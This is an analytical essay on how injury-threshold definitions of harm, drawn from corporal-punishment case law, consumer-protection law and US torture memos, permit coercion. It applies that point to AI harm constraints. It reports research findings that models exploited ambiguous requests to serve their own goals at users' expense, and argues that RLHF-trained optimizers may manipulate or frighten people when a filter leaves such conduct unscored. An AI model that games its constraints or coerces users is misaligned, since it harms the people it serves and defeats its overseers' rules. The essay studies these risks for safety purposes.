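# Injury-based definitions of harm and the coercion they permit, from case law to AI systems

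## Harm limits, injury thresholds and coercion

A harm constraint is a rule that forbids a system from taking any action that counts as harmful, whatever the action would achieve. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use such rules to limit what a system may do in pursuit of its goal. The rule needs a test for harm, and one common test is an injury threshold, under which treatment counts as harm only above a set level of lasting or measurable damage. Teachers, interrogators and regulators worked under injury thresholds long before AI systems existed. The problem with these thresholds is that they can permit coercion, which need not injure anyone. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be, or by removing their acceptable alternatives.

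Some American lenders, for example, fit the cars they finance with a starter-interruption device, which can sound warning tones or disable the car remotely. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, described one loan servicer's use of the device in its complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023). For four days after a missed payment, the device beeped for ten seconds each time the borrower turned the car on or off. Once the borrower was five days late, the servicer disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay.

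Suppose a borrower listens to the beeps for three days and then pays. The car worked throughout, and the borrower has no bruise or diagnosis and has lost only money that was already due. Did the servicer break a rule against harm?

The Bureau sued over at least 7,500 shutdowns and more than 71,000 warnings that the servicer activated in error. It alleged that these caused "substantial injury" because drivers lost the use of their cars, and people who heard the tones by mistake suffered distress and confusion and spent time trying to resolve the problem. It alleged no injury from the device working as designed. Yet the tone is the same whether or not the driver has fallen behind on payments, so the Bureau's distinction depends on what borrowers were entitled to as well as on what they experienced. A test that considered only bodily injury would have allowed all the activations, including those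 made in error.

### A limit beside a goal

Developers train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the system toward answers with high predicted scores. Helpfulness and harmlessness come apart as soon as a user wants help with something dangerous. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, describe what happens when one score has to cover both: more weight on harmlessness can produce refusals, and more weight on helpfulness can produce unsafe answers. The method called Safe RLHF keeps two scores instead. It trains the system to

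maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

Here x is the user's prompt, y the answer, r the learned score for helpfulness, c the learned score for harm (the "cost"), and τ the limit. E is the average over prompts and answers. The middle term keeps the trained system π from drifting too far from its starting version π_ref. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on this setup. It gives limits on toxicity, deception and privacy violations as examples of harmlessness requirements, and requires every version of the system run during training to meet them, including the experimental ones.

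A limit on average cost is weaker than a harm constraint. If τ is 1, a system that gives 999 answers with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 1,000 is within the limit. Chittepu and colleagues raise this objection and propose comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference system, so that training reduces very high costs as well as the average. This is a sensible way to address rare disasters, but it cannot help with a harm that c scores as zero, because the comparison relies on the same scores.

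Other rules apply to single actions. Anthropic sets a short list of absolute prohibitions for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes these prohibitions as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". A model can always comply with all of them at once because it can always refuse.

An optimizer is a system that searches possible actions for the one that scores highest on its objective. With a harm filter in place, it discards the actions the filter forbids and picks the highest-scoring action left. Damage just under the filter's threshold therefore carries no penalty, and neither do bad effects the threshold doesn't measure. If frightening people into agreement scores higher than asking them, and the filter doesn't count fright as harm, the optimizer will frighten people, even without malice.

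Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a language model trained with RLHF and no constraints on its behavior probably has an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation. They also warn that a system with limited data or too little training may never act on that incentive. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) does provide some evidence of models exploiting loopholes. It reports tests in which a model had its own goal, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, along with a duty to comply with the user. The user then made an ambiguous request whose obvious reading conflicted with the model's goal and whose less obvious reading served it. Models picked the reading that served their goal, and so technically complied at the user's expense. This result applies only partly to injury thresholds,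 because the requests were vague and a threshold is meant to be precise. But a model doesn't need a clever misreading to exploit a precise threshold, since the plain reading permits whatever the threshold leaves out.

### The choices inside a threshold

Defining injury takes several decisions, and few rule-makers have written theirs down as fully as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in its 1980 policy statement on unfair trade practices. For the FTC, an injury makes a practice unfair if it is substantial, if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued a car-loan servicer under a test with nearly the same wording.

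Injury thresholds differ in what they measure. The FTC mostly counts financial loss, along with unwarranted risks to health and safety. Emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", though a footnote allows for extreme cases in which someone can also show tangible injury, and cites the law against harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. The CFPB, however, listed distress among the injuries from mistaken beeping. Other rule-makers measure tissue damage or require a psychiatric diagnosis. Measuring tissue damage misses financial harm, such as an emptied bank account, while requiring a diagnosis excludes people who suffer without falling ill or who never see a doctor.

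Injury thresholds also differ in how severe the harm must be and how long it must last. The FTC excludes trivial and speculative harms but sets no minimum duration, and the CFPB counted the loss of a wrongly repossessed car for up to 17 days as an injury. Other thresholds require much longer-lasting harm. *State v. Pendergrass*, an 1837 North Carolina case, depended largely on whether a teacher's whipping did lasting injury. Duration matters a great deal for coercion because pressure only has to last until the person gives in.

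Whether harm meets an injury threshold can depend on whose harm is counted and whether it is added up. The FTC's view is that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect this. Similarly, a monitor inside one car would register a mistaken warning as ten seconds of noise, even though 71,000 such warnings look serious in a court filing.

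The last choice is whether to count only damage that happens, or also damage that might happen or that somebody threatens. The FTC counts a significant risk of concrete harm as injury, and Safe RLHF limits expected cost, so both cover damage that hasn't occurred. Counting risk is different from counting threats, because a threat that works is never carried out. It leaves no damage, and if the person making it is confident of being obeyed, it also creates little expected damage.

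Unlike a harm constraint, the FTC's test weighs injury against benefits. The threshold matters more in a harm constraint because it alone determines what the rule forbids.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and force

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) treats all four as forms of power because they are ways of getting people to do what they would not otherwise have done. A company that sold furnaces door to door in 44 American states can illustrate most of them. Circuit Judge Duffy (1961) upheld an FTC order against it in *Holland Furnace Company v. Federal Trade Commission*.

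Persuading someone means giving them reasons and leaving the decision to them. A salesman who shows a homeowner a real crack in her furnace and explains the danger is persuading her. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. One former Holland employee testified that the colleague training him swore at him for telling a householder that nothing was wrong with her furnace, and told him to condemn it anyway because customers "don't know the difference".

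Holland's staff coerced owners by taking their furnaces apart without permission and refusing to put them back together when asked. They also made owners sign a release from liability before they would reassemble anything. According to the FTC's later summary, the refusals went on until the owners agreed to buy services or parts. An owner in that position can still reason, but she has only one way to warm her cold house. Physical force bypasses her decision altogether, as it would if a salesman shoved her aside on the cellar stairs, though the opinion describes nothing like that. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, notes that some writers class force as a type of coercion. The distinction matters here because a test for bodily damage might detect a shove but would almost certainly miss a dismantled furnace.

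Persuasion, manipulation and coercion are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Blumenthal-Barby (2012) reports in *Between Reason and Coercion* that manipulation in bioethics has usually meant everything between rational persuasion and irresistible threats, which is more a leftover category than a definition. Carroll and colleagues sort influence by awareness. People who know about the influence and assent to it are being persuaded, people who know and don't assent are being coerced, and manipulation requires some concealment. Noggle has a good reply, that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they work without concealment.

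Noggle also retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him down. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. He does it, the police bring him back, and the officer admits him. Noggle calls this manipulation of the situation. By the definition used here, it is closer to coercion, since Smith removed the officer's acceptable alternatives. A rule against hidden influence would not cover this case, because Smith announced his plan in advance.

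Identifying a threat also requires a baseline, the situation with which the outcome is compared. Kiener contrasts an employer who tells a worker to do her job or lose it with one who tells her to sleep with him or lose it. Dismissal would leave her jobless in both cases, but only the second employer proposes to make her worse off than she is entitled to be. Philosophers disagree about whether coercion has to rest on entitlements, but an injury threshold can't distinguish the two cases, because the injury, if there is one, is the same.

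Carroll and colleagues point out that coercion may give an optimizer more certain results than manipulation. They add that coercion had received less attention in research on AI risk.

### Why anyone would want a measurable line

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to choose an injury threshold. Two doctors looking at the same X-ray will usually agree about a fracture, but there is no comparable image of degradation. Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer judgment to rules, grant that clear rules make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to talk a model into bad behavior. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of their document, adds that bright lines make a model's actions easier to test. That matters a lot to a developer who has to check millions of outputs.

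A measurable threshold also lets people know in advance what is prohibited. The FTC wrote its 1980 statement partly because businesses and lawyers were unsure what "unfair" covered, and it told Congress that focusing on injury was the best way to ensure the agency acted responsibly.

The injury threshold also permits ordinary conduct. The FTC did not want to ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about proposals to treat all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation. A tutoring system that chooses the order of a student's math exercises is meant to change what the student believes, so forbidding that influence would make the system useless.

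One argument for an injury threshold is that it catches nearly all unethical conduct. By 1964 the FTC had three criteria for unfairness: injury to consumers, violation of public policy, and unethical or unscrupulous conduct. In 1980 it dropped the third as a separate ground, writing that truly unethical conduct "will almost always injure consumers or violate public policy as well" and that it had never needed to rely on the ethical test alone. If that holds in general, a richer definition of harm is unnecessary.

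The assumption that unscrupulous practices also injure people may well have held for the FTC. Holland Furnace's customers paid for things they had not wanted, and the FTC counts lost money as injury, so an injury test caught the coercion. A test based on tissue damage would have allowed the same conduct. The FTC was also generalizing from human sellers, few of whom search for unscrupulous practices that injure no one. An optimizer facing an injury threshold does search for such practices whenever they score well. Congress had seen a related problem in 1914, when it declined to list unfair practices because sellers would find ways around any list.

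The first question is what an injury threshold permits when a system optimizes against it, and in particular whether it permits coercion. The second is what a richer definition, based on coercion itself, dignity or capability, would add, how much harder it would be to check, and how much ordinary influence it would rule out.

Much of the evidence on what injury thresholds permit comes from law, where courts have long decided which treatment falls below them. This evidence applies to AI systems only by analogy. A judge applies the threshold after the act, to a person who may fear disgrace or prison and who probably never studied the rule for gaps. An AI system filters the options its search produces before it acts, often using a learned score. Conduct that one statute permits may also still violate another, such as a law against extortion or false imprisonment, whereas a system with a single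 constraint has no such backup. However, a developer can rewrite a bad rule in an afternoon and test the new one before anyone gets hurt, which no legislature can do. Court records can show what people did, and what judges permitted, under a rule that counted only injury, but finding out whether an AI system would find the same gaps requires evidence from AI systems.

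## Court decisions on corporal punishment

In *State v. Pendergrass* (1837), the North Carolina Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a teacher who had whipped a girl of six or seven at a school for small children. The teacher used a switch after milder treatment had failed. The whipping left marks that disappeared within a few days, as did two others, on the girl's arm and neck, that had apparently come from something larger. The trial judge had told the jurors to convict if they believed the teacher had whipped so young a child hard enough to leave those marks.

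Judge Gaston, who wrote the opinion, held that teachers had authority to inflict "temporary pain" but not to cause "lasting mischief". Lasting mischief covered disfigurement, any other permanent injury, and punishment that seriously endangered life, limb or health. He wrote that the jurors should have acquitted unless the whipping had caused or threatened lasting injury or the teacher had acted from malice, no matter how severe the pain was or how disproportionate it seemed to them.

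### A limit on a power to coerce

Gaston based this distinction on the purpose of punishment. Parents have a duty to raise useful and virtuous members of society, and he thought they could not do so "without the ability to command obedience". Teachers hold the same power on the parents' behalf. The law allows them to cause pain for the child's welfare, so permanent injury defeats the purpose, while temporary pain may serve it.

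The rule therefore presupposes that teachers may coerce pupils. A pupil who must either obey or be whipped has no acceptable alternative to obeying, and the injury threshold only limits how severely she can be whipped for refusing. It is less clear that the teacher threatens to make her worse off than she is entitled to be, because the threshold also determines what she is entitled to, and under this rule no pupil has a right to be spared temporary pain. Anyone who defines harm by injury and coercion by entitlement can end up concluding that such threats are not coercive.

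A whipping likely to cause lasting injury was unlawful even if it caused none, so the rule covered some harm that had not happened yet. But only a risk of lasting injury counted. If a teacher kept order by threatening a whipping every morning, the rule would not forbid the threatened whippings as long as each stayed within the limit.

Gaston also assumed, without offering evidence, that temporary pain does not affect a child's future welfare. Later studies of physical punishment have tested this claim.

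His other reasons were practical. A court would struggle to establish the child's behavior over the preceding weeks, her temperament, and which milder methods the teacher had already tried. He therefore presumed that the teacher had judged correctly. He admitted that this would let teachers commit "acts of indiscreet severity" without legal consequences, and he relied on parental affection and public opinion to restrain them. These may have restrained a village schoolmistress, but they would do much less to restrain an AI system that pressures one person in a private conversation.

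### What malice adds

Under the rule, the prosecution could win by showing either that the punishment had caused or threatened permanent injury or that the teacher had acted from malice. A teacher who neither caused nor threatened such injury could still be convicted if she had whipped a child to gratify her own "bad passions". Jurors had to decide whether she had acted honestly, according to her own sense of right, or had used duty as a pretext.

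Suppose the teacher were an optimizer that scored points for a quiet classroom. It would whip children whenever whipping produced the most quiet, stopping short of lasting injury. It would have no passions to gratify and no need for a pretext, because its designers asked for quiet. The rule's ban on malice would therefore never apply, and only the ban on lasting injury would limit the whipping.

A court could improve the second limb by making it a test of purpose that doesn't require malice. The teacher's authority existed for the child's welfare, and a system that whips children to keep them quiet isn't serving that purpose. But this is not the test Gaston gave the jury. He would punish only "wickedness of purpose", not errors of judgment, and a designer who sincerely mistook quiet for welfare would have made an error of judgment.

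The malice limb did little to restrain even people. In *State v. Rhodes* (1868), a jury found that a husband had struck his wife Elizabeth three times with a switch about as thick as one of his fingers, with no provocation except some words that the witness couldn't remember. The state argued that unprovoked violence must be malicious. Judge Reade disagreed, saying the abuse had to be so gross that everyone would say at once that it was purely malicious and cruel. He reasoned that no court could know what her words had meant to her husband, or what had happened an hour before.

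### Wives and a sixteen-year-old

The trial judge in *Rhodes* had ruled for the husband on the theory that a husband had a right to whip his wife with a switch no thicker than his thumb. Reade rejected this right but upheld the ruling, writing that the courts would not interfere in family government unless someone inflicted or threatened "permanent or malicious injury", or one party's condition became intolerable. The standard was "the effect produced, and not the manner of producing it", so the thickness of the switch was irrelevant.

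The injury threshold in *Pendergrass* rested on a teacher's duty to educate a child. Reade applied much the same threshold to a relationship in which, by his own account, neither person had authority to whip the other, so the teacher's duty could not justify it. He argued instead that exposing a household to public curiosity did more damage than "trifling violence".

He knew that injury was not the only way to hurt someone. In refined households, he wrote, "a look cuts like a knife, and a word strikes like a hammer". He took this as a reason for courts not to intervene, because people differ so much in what wounds them that no single jury instruction could suit every family. Yet he also reported that courts hearing divorce cases had sometimes found insults, indignities and neglect sufficient without any violence, so judges could evidently assess such treatment when deciding whether to end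 a marriage.

Eighteen years later, in *State v. Fred Jones* (Smith, 1886), the same court heard the case of a father convicted of beating his sixteen-year-old daughter. She testified that he hit her about twenty-five times with a switch, went into the house, came back and hit her five more times, choked her, and threw her to the ground hard enough to dislocate her thumb. One witness saw her tongue hanging out while he choked her. The father and her stepmother said that she had stolen a few cents and that he never punished her in anger. She had no permanent injury.

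The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict if they found the punishment "cruel and excessive". Chief Justice Smith ordered a new trial, holding that a conviction required permanent injury or malice. He called the beating needlessly severe but said the trial judge's test gave jurors no rule of law to guide them. Under that test, he reasoned, any act of parental discipline could be prosecuted at the child's request, and the father would have to defend himself by exposing years of misbehavior at home.

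Smith quoted the older language about punishment that endangers life, but when he restated the test he mentioned only permanent injury, so his version no longer covered serious danger that caused no lasting damage. He never considered whether choking a girl until her tongue hung out had put her life at risk.

The argument from workability has some force, because "cruel" means different things to different jurors. But malice is no easier to define or prove than cruelty, and the North Carolina judges let juries decide whether there was malice. Smith also acknowledged that some decisions elsewhere supported the test he rejected. In 1977 the US Supreme Court described a version of that test, under which teachers may use reasonable but not excessive force, as the common-law rule across the country.

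The vaguer test survived, but it doesn't necessarily work well. In *Where and How to Draw the Line Between Reasonable Corporal Punishment and Abuse*, Coleman, Dodge and Campbell (2010) found that few if any American states had defined "reasonable" punishment or abuse clearly enough to guide the people who apply the law, and that outcomes for families were often inconsistent. Like the North Carolina judges, they wanted more precise definitions, but they disagreed with the judges about what those definitions should measure.

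### Modern American law

The 1977 case concerned James Ingraham, an eighth-grader in Dade County, Florida, who had been slow to respond to a teacher's instructions. School staff held him over a table and hit him more than twenty times with a wooden paddle. He needed medical attention for a hematoma, a mass of clotted blood under the skin, and missed several days of school. Another student, Roosevelt Andrews, lost the full use of an arm for a week.

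The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment protects people convicted of crimes and does not apply to school discipline. It also held that a school need not give a student notice or a hearing before paddling him. The Court left the limit to state law and did not say that Ingraham's injuries were acceptable. It reasoned that schools are open places where other people can see mistreatment, and that families can sue over it.

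Justice White, in dissent, pointed out that a prisoner beaten for breaking a rule could invoke the Constitution, while a schoolchild beaten for the same thing could not. He also objected to relying on lawsuits, because a teacher who paddled a student by mistake but in good faith would owe nothing, and no later judgment could undo the pain. Both objections seem right, but they concern which protections apply and when, and White did not think the Constitution prohibited moderate spanking.

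Florida's statute at the time also banned "degrading" punishment. The ban might have covered treatment that left no injury, but according to the majority, officials had interpreted it as a restatement of the common-law rule against excessive force. Under that interpretation, the word "degrading" added little to the existing rule.

The closest modern equivalent of *Pendergrass* comes from Virginia. In *Tina Dione Woodson v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Lorish, 2022), the Court of Appeals reversed the convictions of a mother who had hit her twelve-year-old twins with the soft end of a belt. She had found a message on her son's phone and wanted to know who had given out the number, and each twin blamed the other. The daughter said the belt hit her more than six to ten times. The trial judge had sentenced the mother to six months in jail on each of two counts, with all but fifteen days of each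 suspended.

Lorish set out a two-step test. A punishment falls outside the parent's privilege if it causes significant physical harm, meaning "something more than mere transient pain or minor temporary marks". Even without such harm, a court may convict if the circumstances show the child was at risk of serious harm. These include the child's age and size, the instrument, and whether the parent was in a rage. The threshold is lower than North Carolina's was, since an injury can be significant without being permanent, but the marks on the girl in *Pendergrass*, which faded in days, might still have fallen below it.

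The twins had told a police officer at their school that they did not feel safe going home. Lorish called this a matter of serious concern but found too little evidence that their mother was the cause, because the son had also described a whipping from his father that weekend. There was also too little evidence that the fear came from this particular punishment. The difficulty of attributing fear to one act is a fair argument for measuring injuries, but the injuries in this case were also hard to measure. An investigator saw bruises and belt marks on the daughter, while two family services specialists who interviewed the twins later that day saw some discoloration but nothing they would call bruising.

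The threshold also had a better justification than Reade's worry about exposing family life to public view. State intervention can put a parent in jail or remove a child from home, and Lorish noted that it falls disproportionately on low-income families and families of color. If a broader definition of harm leads to more mistaken interventions, those families will suffer most from them.

Other states define harm more broadly. Lorish cites a 2015 Massachusetts decision under which a parent loses the privilege by causing, or creating a substantial risk of, either physical harm beyond fleeting pain or "gross degradation, or severe mental distress". Courts can evidently adopt such a test without abolishing corporal punishment. Because the test requires "gross" degradation or "severe" distress, it would still miss a moderate threat that frightens a child into obedience.

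A second Virginia case, *Lorenzo Tiamzon Marshall v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Ortiz, 2024), involved a forced confession. A father suspected his eleven-year-old son of throwing his medicine in the trash. When the boy denied it, the father pushed him against a door, demanded "confess, now", and questioned him for about ten minutes, much of the time yelling inches from his face. He then put the boy in a chokehold, dragged him to the ground, spanked him three times and slapped his face. The father kept up the pressure until the boy admitted that he had lied.

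The father's lawyer asked the trial judge to dismiss both charges because there was "no evidence of any significant physical injury". The judge refused, but he acquitted the father of assault and battery because he found no significant harm and held that the parental privilege covered the blows. He convicted the father of cruel treatment for the whole episode. Ortiz held that the privilege extends to all parental discipline, including shouting and belittling, and reversed the conviction because the judge had not considered whether the privilege covered the cruelty charge.

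The case went back to the trial court, which could still find the father's conduct excessive, and the opinion is unpublished. The father used force to get the confession, but the legal argument was about injury and privilege, so nobody had to decide whether a parent may do that.

It also weakens one of the arguments from *Pendergrass*. Cameras in the house had recorded the encounter, so the court could tell what had happened and in what tone. The remaining disagreement was about which conduct the law should count. An AI developer with complete logs of its system's conversations would be in a similar position.

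### The return of malice in Texas

On June 5, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court upheld the termination of a mother's rights to her eldest daughter. The law it applied does not require that the child be injured. A Texas court can end a parent's rights if the parent endangered the child's "physical or emotional well-being" and termination is in the child's best interest. Justice Bland, who dissented in part because she would also have ended the father's rights to his own children, cited an older Texas decision that the child need not actually suffer injury.

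Justice Hawkins, writing for the court in *In the Interest of K.N., K.L., K.L., and K.L., Children*, described years of beatings and bruises, a shoulder injury, dragging by the hair, and food deprivation. He also treated emotional abuse as a separate category. Only Karen had to sit or stand against a wall, by most accounts for hours, sometimes while she watched her siblings play outside, and she often had to eat alone. Her mother told her that if she reported the abuse, she would go to a foster home where people would treat her worse.

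The threat is coercion on any definition, and it left no mark. Hawkins wrote that the mother had "coerced her into silence". But he used the threat mainly as evidence of how bad things were at home, because Karen now risked foster care by telling a teacher, though the idea had terrified her a year earlier. He left the threat out of his closing list of what she had suffered. Because there was so much physical abuse, the decision also leaves open whether the emotional abuse alone would have been enough.

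The New Republic's *Will the Texas Supreme Court Legalize Child Abuse?* warned before the ruling that a new parental-rights amendment to the state constitution might protect such treatment. The article does not name the case but is almost certainly about this one. It lists belt beatings, wall sits lasting hours, food deprivation and kneeling on rice, all of which are in the record, and names two advocacy groups that filed briefs in the case. The court declined to interpret the amendment, saying only that its decision did not conflict with the amendment. Hawkins also cautioned lower courts that reasonable corporal punishment is not a ground for ending a parent's rights.

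Chief Justice Blacklock agreed with the result in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. In his view, courts must first ask whether the parent had a genuinely parental motive, "to modify the child's behavior or provide moral instruction", or a criminal one, to injure the child. He wrote that it is "not nearly enough" for a jury to find the methods excessive, because jurors in one Texas city may see abuse where jurors in another see old-fashioned discipline. He found clear evidence of malice in Karen's case. When nobody questions the parent's motive, he suggested, courts should perhaps defer if a reasonable observer could think the conduct was legitimate discipline.

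That last suggestion would still leave an outer limit on severity. But its motive test is even less useful against an optimizer than the one in *Pendergrass*. A system that coerces people to reach its goal aims only to modify their behavior and has no desire to injure them, so it would have the first of Blacklock's acceptable motives and lack the forbidden one. A jury can infer malice from Karen's treatment because people who do such things usually mean to hurt, but that inference fails for an agent that would do them only because they worked.

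### Degradation in Europe

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits degrading punishment, with or without injury or malice. A court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged fifteen, to three strokes of a birch for assaulting a classmate, and police administered them at the station. He was sore for many days, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom*. The European Court of Human Rights found the punishment degrading in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978). Under the North Carolina rule, the birching would have been lawful unless someone proved malice, because soreness that passes is "temporary pain".

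Fifteen years later the same court considered another case involving three strokes and reached the opposite result. The headteacher of a private school had hit a seven-year-old boy, Costello-Roberts, on the bottom with a rubber-soled gym shoe. The Independent's *'Slippering' pupil is not degrading punishment* reported that the judges held this was not severe enough to violate Article 3. They reached this conclusion even though the school imposed the punishment automatically, the boy had been there only five weeks, and he had to wait three days for the punishment after being told about it.

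Unlike the punishment in the 1993 case, Tyrer's was a criminal sentence carried out by police, and he was hit with a birch, which is worse than a gym shoe. Still, the 1993 decision shows that a test based on degradation instead of injury also has a threshold. Someone has to decide how much degradation is too much, and the court found that a small boy's three days of dread did not reach that level.

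Scotland and Wales have since gone further than the court required. According to *Smacking*, a note by the English law firm Stevens & Bolton, corporal punishment of children became illegal in Scotland in 2020 and in Wales in 2022, but a parent in England may still smack a child if it amounts to "reasonable punishment" under section 58 of the Children Act 2004. That depends on factors such as the child's age and the nature of the smack. A High Court judge had to correct Home Office guidance that wrongly suggested smacking is always illegal.

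A complete ban on hitting is easier to state than a standard of reasonableness, and it removes the need to inspect bruises. But it doesn't by itself cover a parent who gets obedience in other ways, as Karen's mother did when she threatened Karen with a foster home.

### Functional impairment

Coleman and colleagues, two legal scholars and a psychologist, propose that courts count damage to a child's intellectual and emotional development when deciding whether corporal punishment went too far, because judges justify the punishment by its supposed benefits for that development. They note that many judges consider only physical injury. In 2006, for example, a North Carolina appeals court considered only the physical evidence, although the children were afraid to go home to their father.

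They would therefore draw the line at functional impairment, a short-term or lasting loss of a person's ability to manage daily life, physically or emotionally. Under their model law, a parent may use force if it is reasonable to think that the child's behavior warrants discipline and the force neither causes nor risks functional impairment. Once the parent offers some evidence of both, the state has to disprove the claim.

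This test is better than one that requires permanent injury. Ingraham, who missed several days of school, would have a strong claim, and so would the daughter in *Jones*, whose thumb was dislocated. The first condition is also useful because it is objective. A court would ask whether discipline was warranted and would not need to find malice, so the condition could apply to an agent with no feelings about what it was doing.

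The proposal would not count most obedience won by fear as harm. Coleman and colleagues say that fear of corporal punishment is not in itself a functional impairment, and they list immediate compliance among the possible benefits of mild punishment. A child may be impaired if her fear spreads beyond the punishment itself, so that she is terrified of being alone with a parent or no longer feels secure with them. Karen, who hid from her mother in a closet, very likely was impaired. A child who obeys because she is frightened, but who otherwise eats, sleeps and does her schoolwork, is not. An optimizer working within this limit would have an incentive to keep people just frightened enough to comply.

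The requirement of a good reason for discipline does not fill this gap, because the model law makes an exception for parents who had no reasonable disciplinary motive but caused no more than minimal harm. A parent who frightened a child for a selfish purpose would fail the requirement, but would not face a child abuse charge if the harm was minimal. The exception is sensible if the aim is to keep the state out of trivial incidents, but it brings back an injury threshold for exactly the cases in which coercion has no justification.

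Functional impairment is also much harder to check than a fracture. Coleman and colleagues concede that, outside extreme cases, researchers can't show scientifically that six swats will impair a child and four will not. The effect depends heavily on what the punishment means to the child, including whether she takes it as a lesson or as rejection. They want expert witnesses to help courts assess impairment, but those experts would do so after the punishment and could examine the child. A filter on an AI system's actions would have to predict impairment before the system acts, and may have only a few messages from the person to go on.

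A court applying the functional impairment test would probably still have found for the teacher in *Pendergrass* if the girl went back to her desk and did her lessons, even though she was frightened.

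## Legal definitions of torture in interrogation

The legal definitions of torture that mattered most in American interrogations after 2001 start from how much the prisoner suffers. The law on torture mostly doesn't treat coercion as the wrong, even though an interrogator who hurts a prisoner to make him talk is using pain to coerce him. The interrogator can't claim to be acting for the prisoner's own good, as the teacher in *Pendergrass* could when she whipped a girl.

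Article 1 of the UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, covers severe pain or suffering intentionally inflicted by an official or with an official's consent or acquiescence. The US Congress passed a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2340, to carry out the Convention. The statute applies outside the United States to people who act with official authority and have the victim in their custody or control.

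| | Convention, Article 1 | US statute, section 2340 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Severe pain or suffering, physical or mental | The same |
| Duration | No minimum | No minimum for physical pain; mental suffering must amount to "prolonged mental harm" |
| Purpose | Information, a confession, punishment, intimidation, coercion, discrimination or something similar | None required |
| Intent | The pain is intentional | The official "specifically intended" the pain |
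| Causes of mental suffering | Any | Four listed causes |

The Convention mentions coercion only as a reason for inflicting severe pain or suffering, so an official who coerces a prisoner without causing either has not tortured him. The American statute does not require a prosecutor to prove why the official acted, but it adds an injury threshold that applies only to mental suffering. The mental harm must last, and it must come from one of four causes: severe physical pain or the threat of it; drugs or other procedures meant to "disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality", or the threat of them; a threat of imminent death; or a threat to do such things to another person.

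### Severe pain

In 2002 the CIA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, what this statute prohibited. The CIA was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members. The office's answer, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (Bybee, 2002), concluded that the statute reaches only extreme acts. Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed it on August 1. John Yoo, one of his deputies, had drafted most of it. In a classified memorandum the same day, Bybee approved specific methods for interrogating Zubaydah.

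Bybee began with dictionaries, from which he concluded that severe pain is pain that is hard to endure. He then found the phrase "severe pain" in other federal statutes, which dealt with health benefits. These define a medical emergency as a condition with acute symptoms, possibly including severe pain, that would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious damage to the patient's health without immediate treatment. He inferred that pain amounts to torture only at the level ordinarily associated with an injury "such as death, organ failure, or serious impairment of body functions".

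The inference fails because the benefits statutes treat severe pain as a possible sign of an emergency, which doesn't imply that pain without an emergency is mild. Someone with a migraine can be in severe pain and in no danger of losing an organ. The Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009) later found that the paraphrase had also made the statutes sound harsher than they were, by changing "serious jeopardy" to health into "death" and "serious dysfunction" of an organ into "organ failure". When investigators asked Yoo to describe the pain of death, he said he assumed it was very painful but didn't know.

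Bybee's definition of torture excluded pain that a prisoner can barely stand but that is less severe than the pain of a grave injury. For example, a federal court had held that a Bosnian Serb tortured a kneeling prisoner by hitting him and kicking him in the stomach. Bybee wrote that the court would have been wrong if this had been an isolated incident, because the pain was not severe enough.

Bybee and Yoo replied to their critics that their definition compared the prisoner's pain with the pain of a serious injury, and did not require organ failure or any other injury to occur. Bybee argued that "no rational interrogator" could take this as permission to hurt someone up to the point of organ failure, and Yoo said he was writing for a small and sophisticated legal audience. They are right that the text did not require an injury. Margolis (2010), the senior official who reviewed the investigation,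 agreed in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* that the definition was not strictly limited to cases ending in organ failure or death. But he thought the measure had no clear meaning, since people can die or lose an organ without much pain.

The reply is less convincing as an account of how people used the advice. On August 2 a CIA lawyer cabled the site where Zubaydah was being held. According to the Office of Professional Responsibility, the lawyer told staff that the methods should not produce severe pain or suffering, and gave death and grave injuries, such as the loss of a limb or an organ, as examples of what to avoid. Within a day, a comparison between pains had become something very close to an injury threshold. This was predictable, because an interrogator cannot measure another person's pain but can easily see the loss of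 a limb.

### Lasting mental harm from a closed list of causes

The US torture statute required "prolonged mental harm". In a 2002 Justice Department memo, Jay Bybee interpreted this as significant psychological harm "lasting for months or even years", such as post-traumatic stress disorder or chronic depression. He excluded the strain of a long and intense interrogation of the kind local police might conduct. He also concluded that the interrogator must specifically intend the lasting harm, not just the threat that caused it.

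Terror that fades soon after the prisoner gives in is therefore outside the definition, however severe it was. Suppose an interrogator threatens to kill a prisoner on the spot, and the prisoner believes him, talks within a minute and recovers within a week. The statute lists threats of imminent death, but this one isn't torture because it caused no lasting harm, and a threat is less likely to qualify the faster it works.

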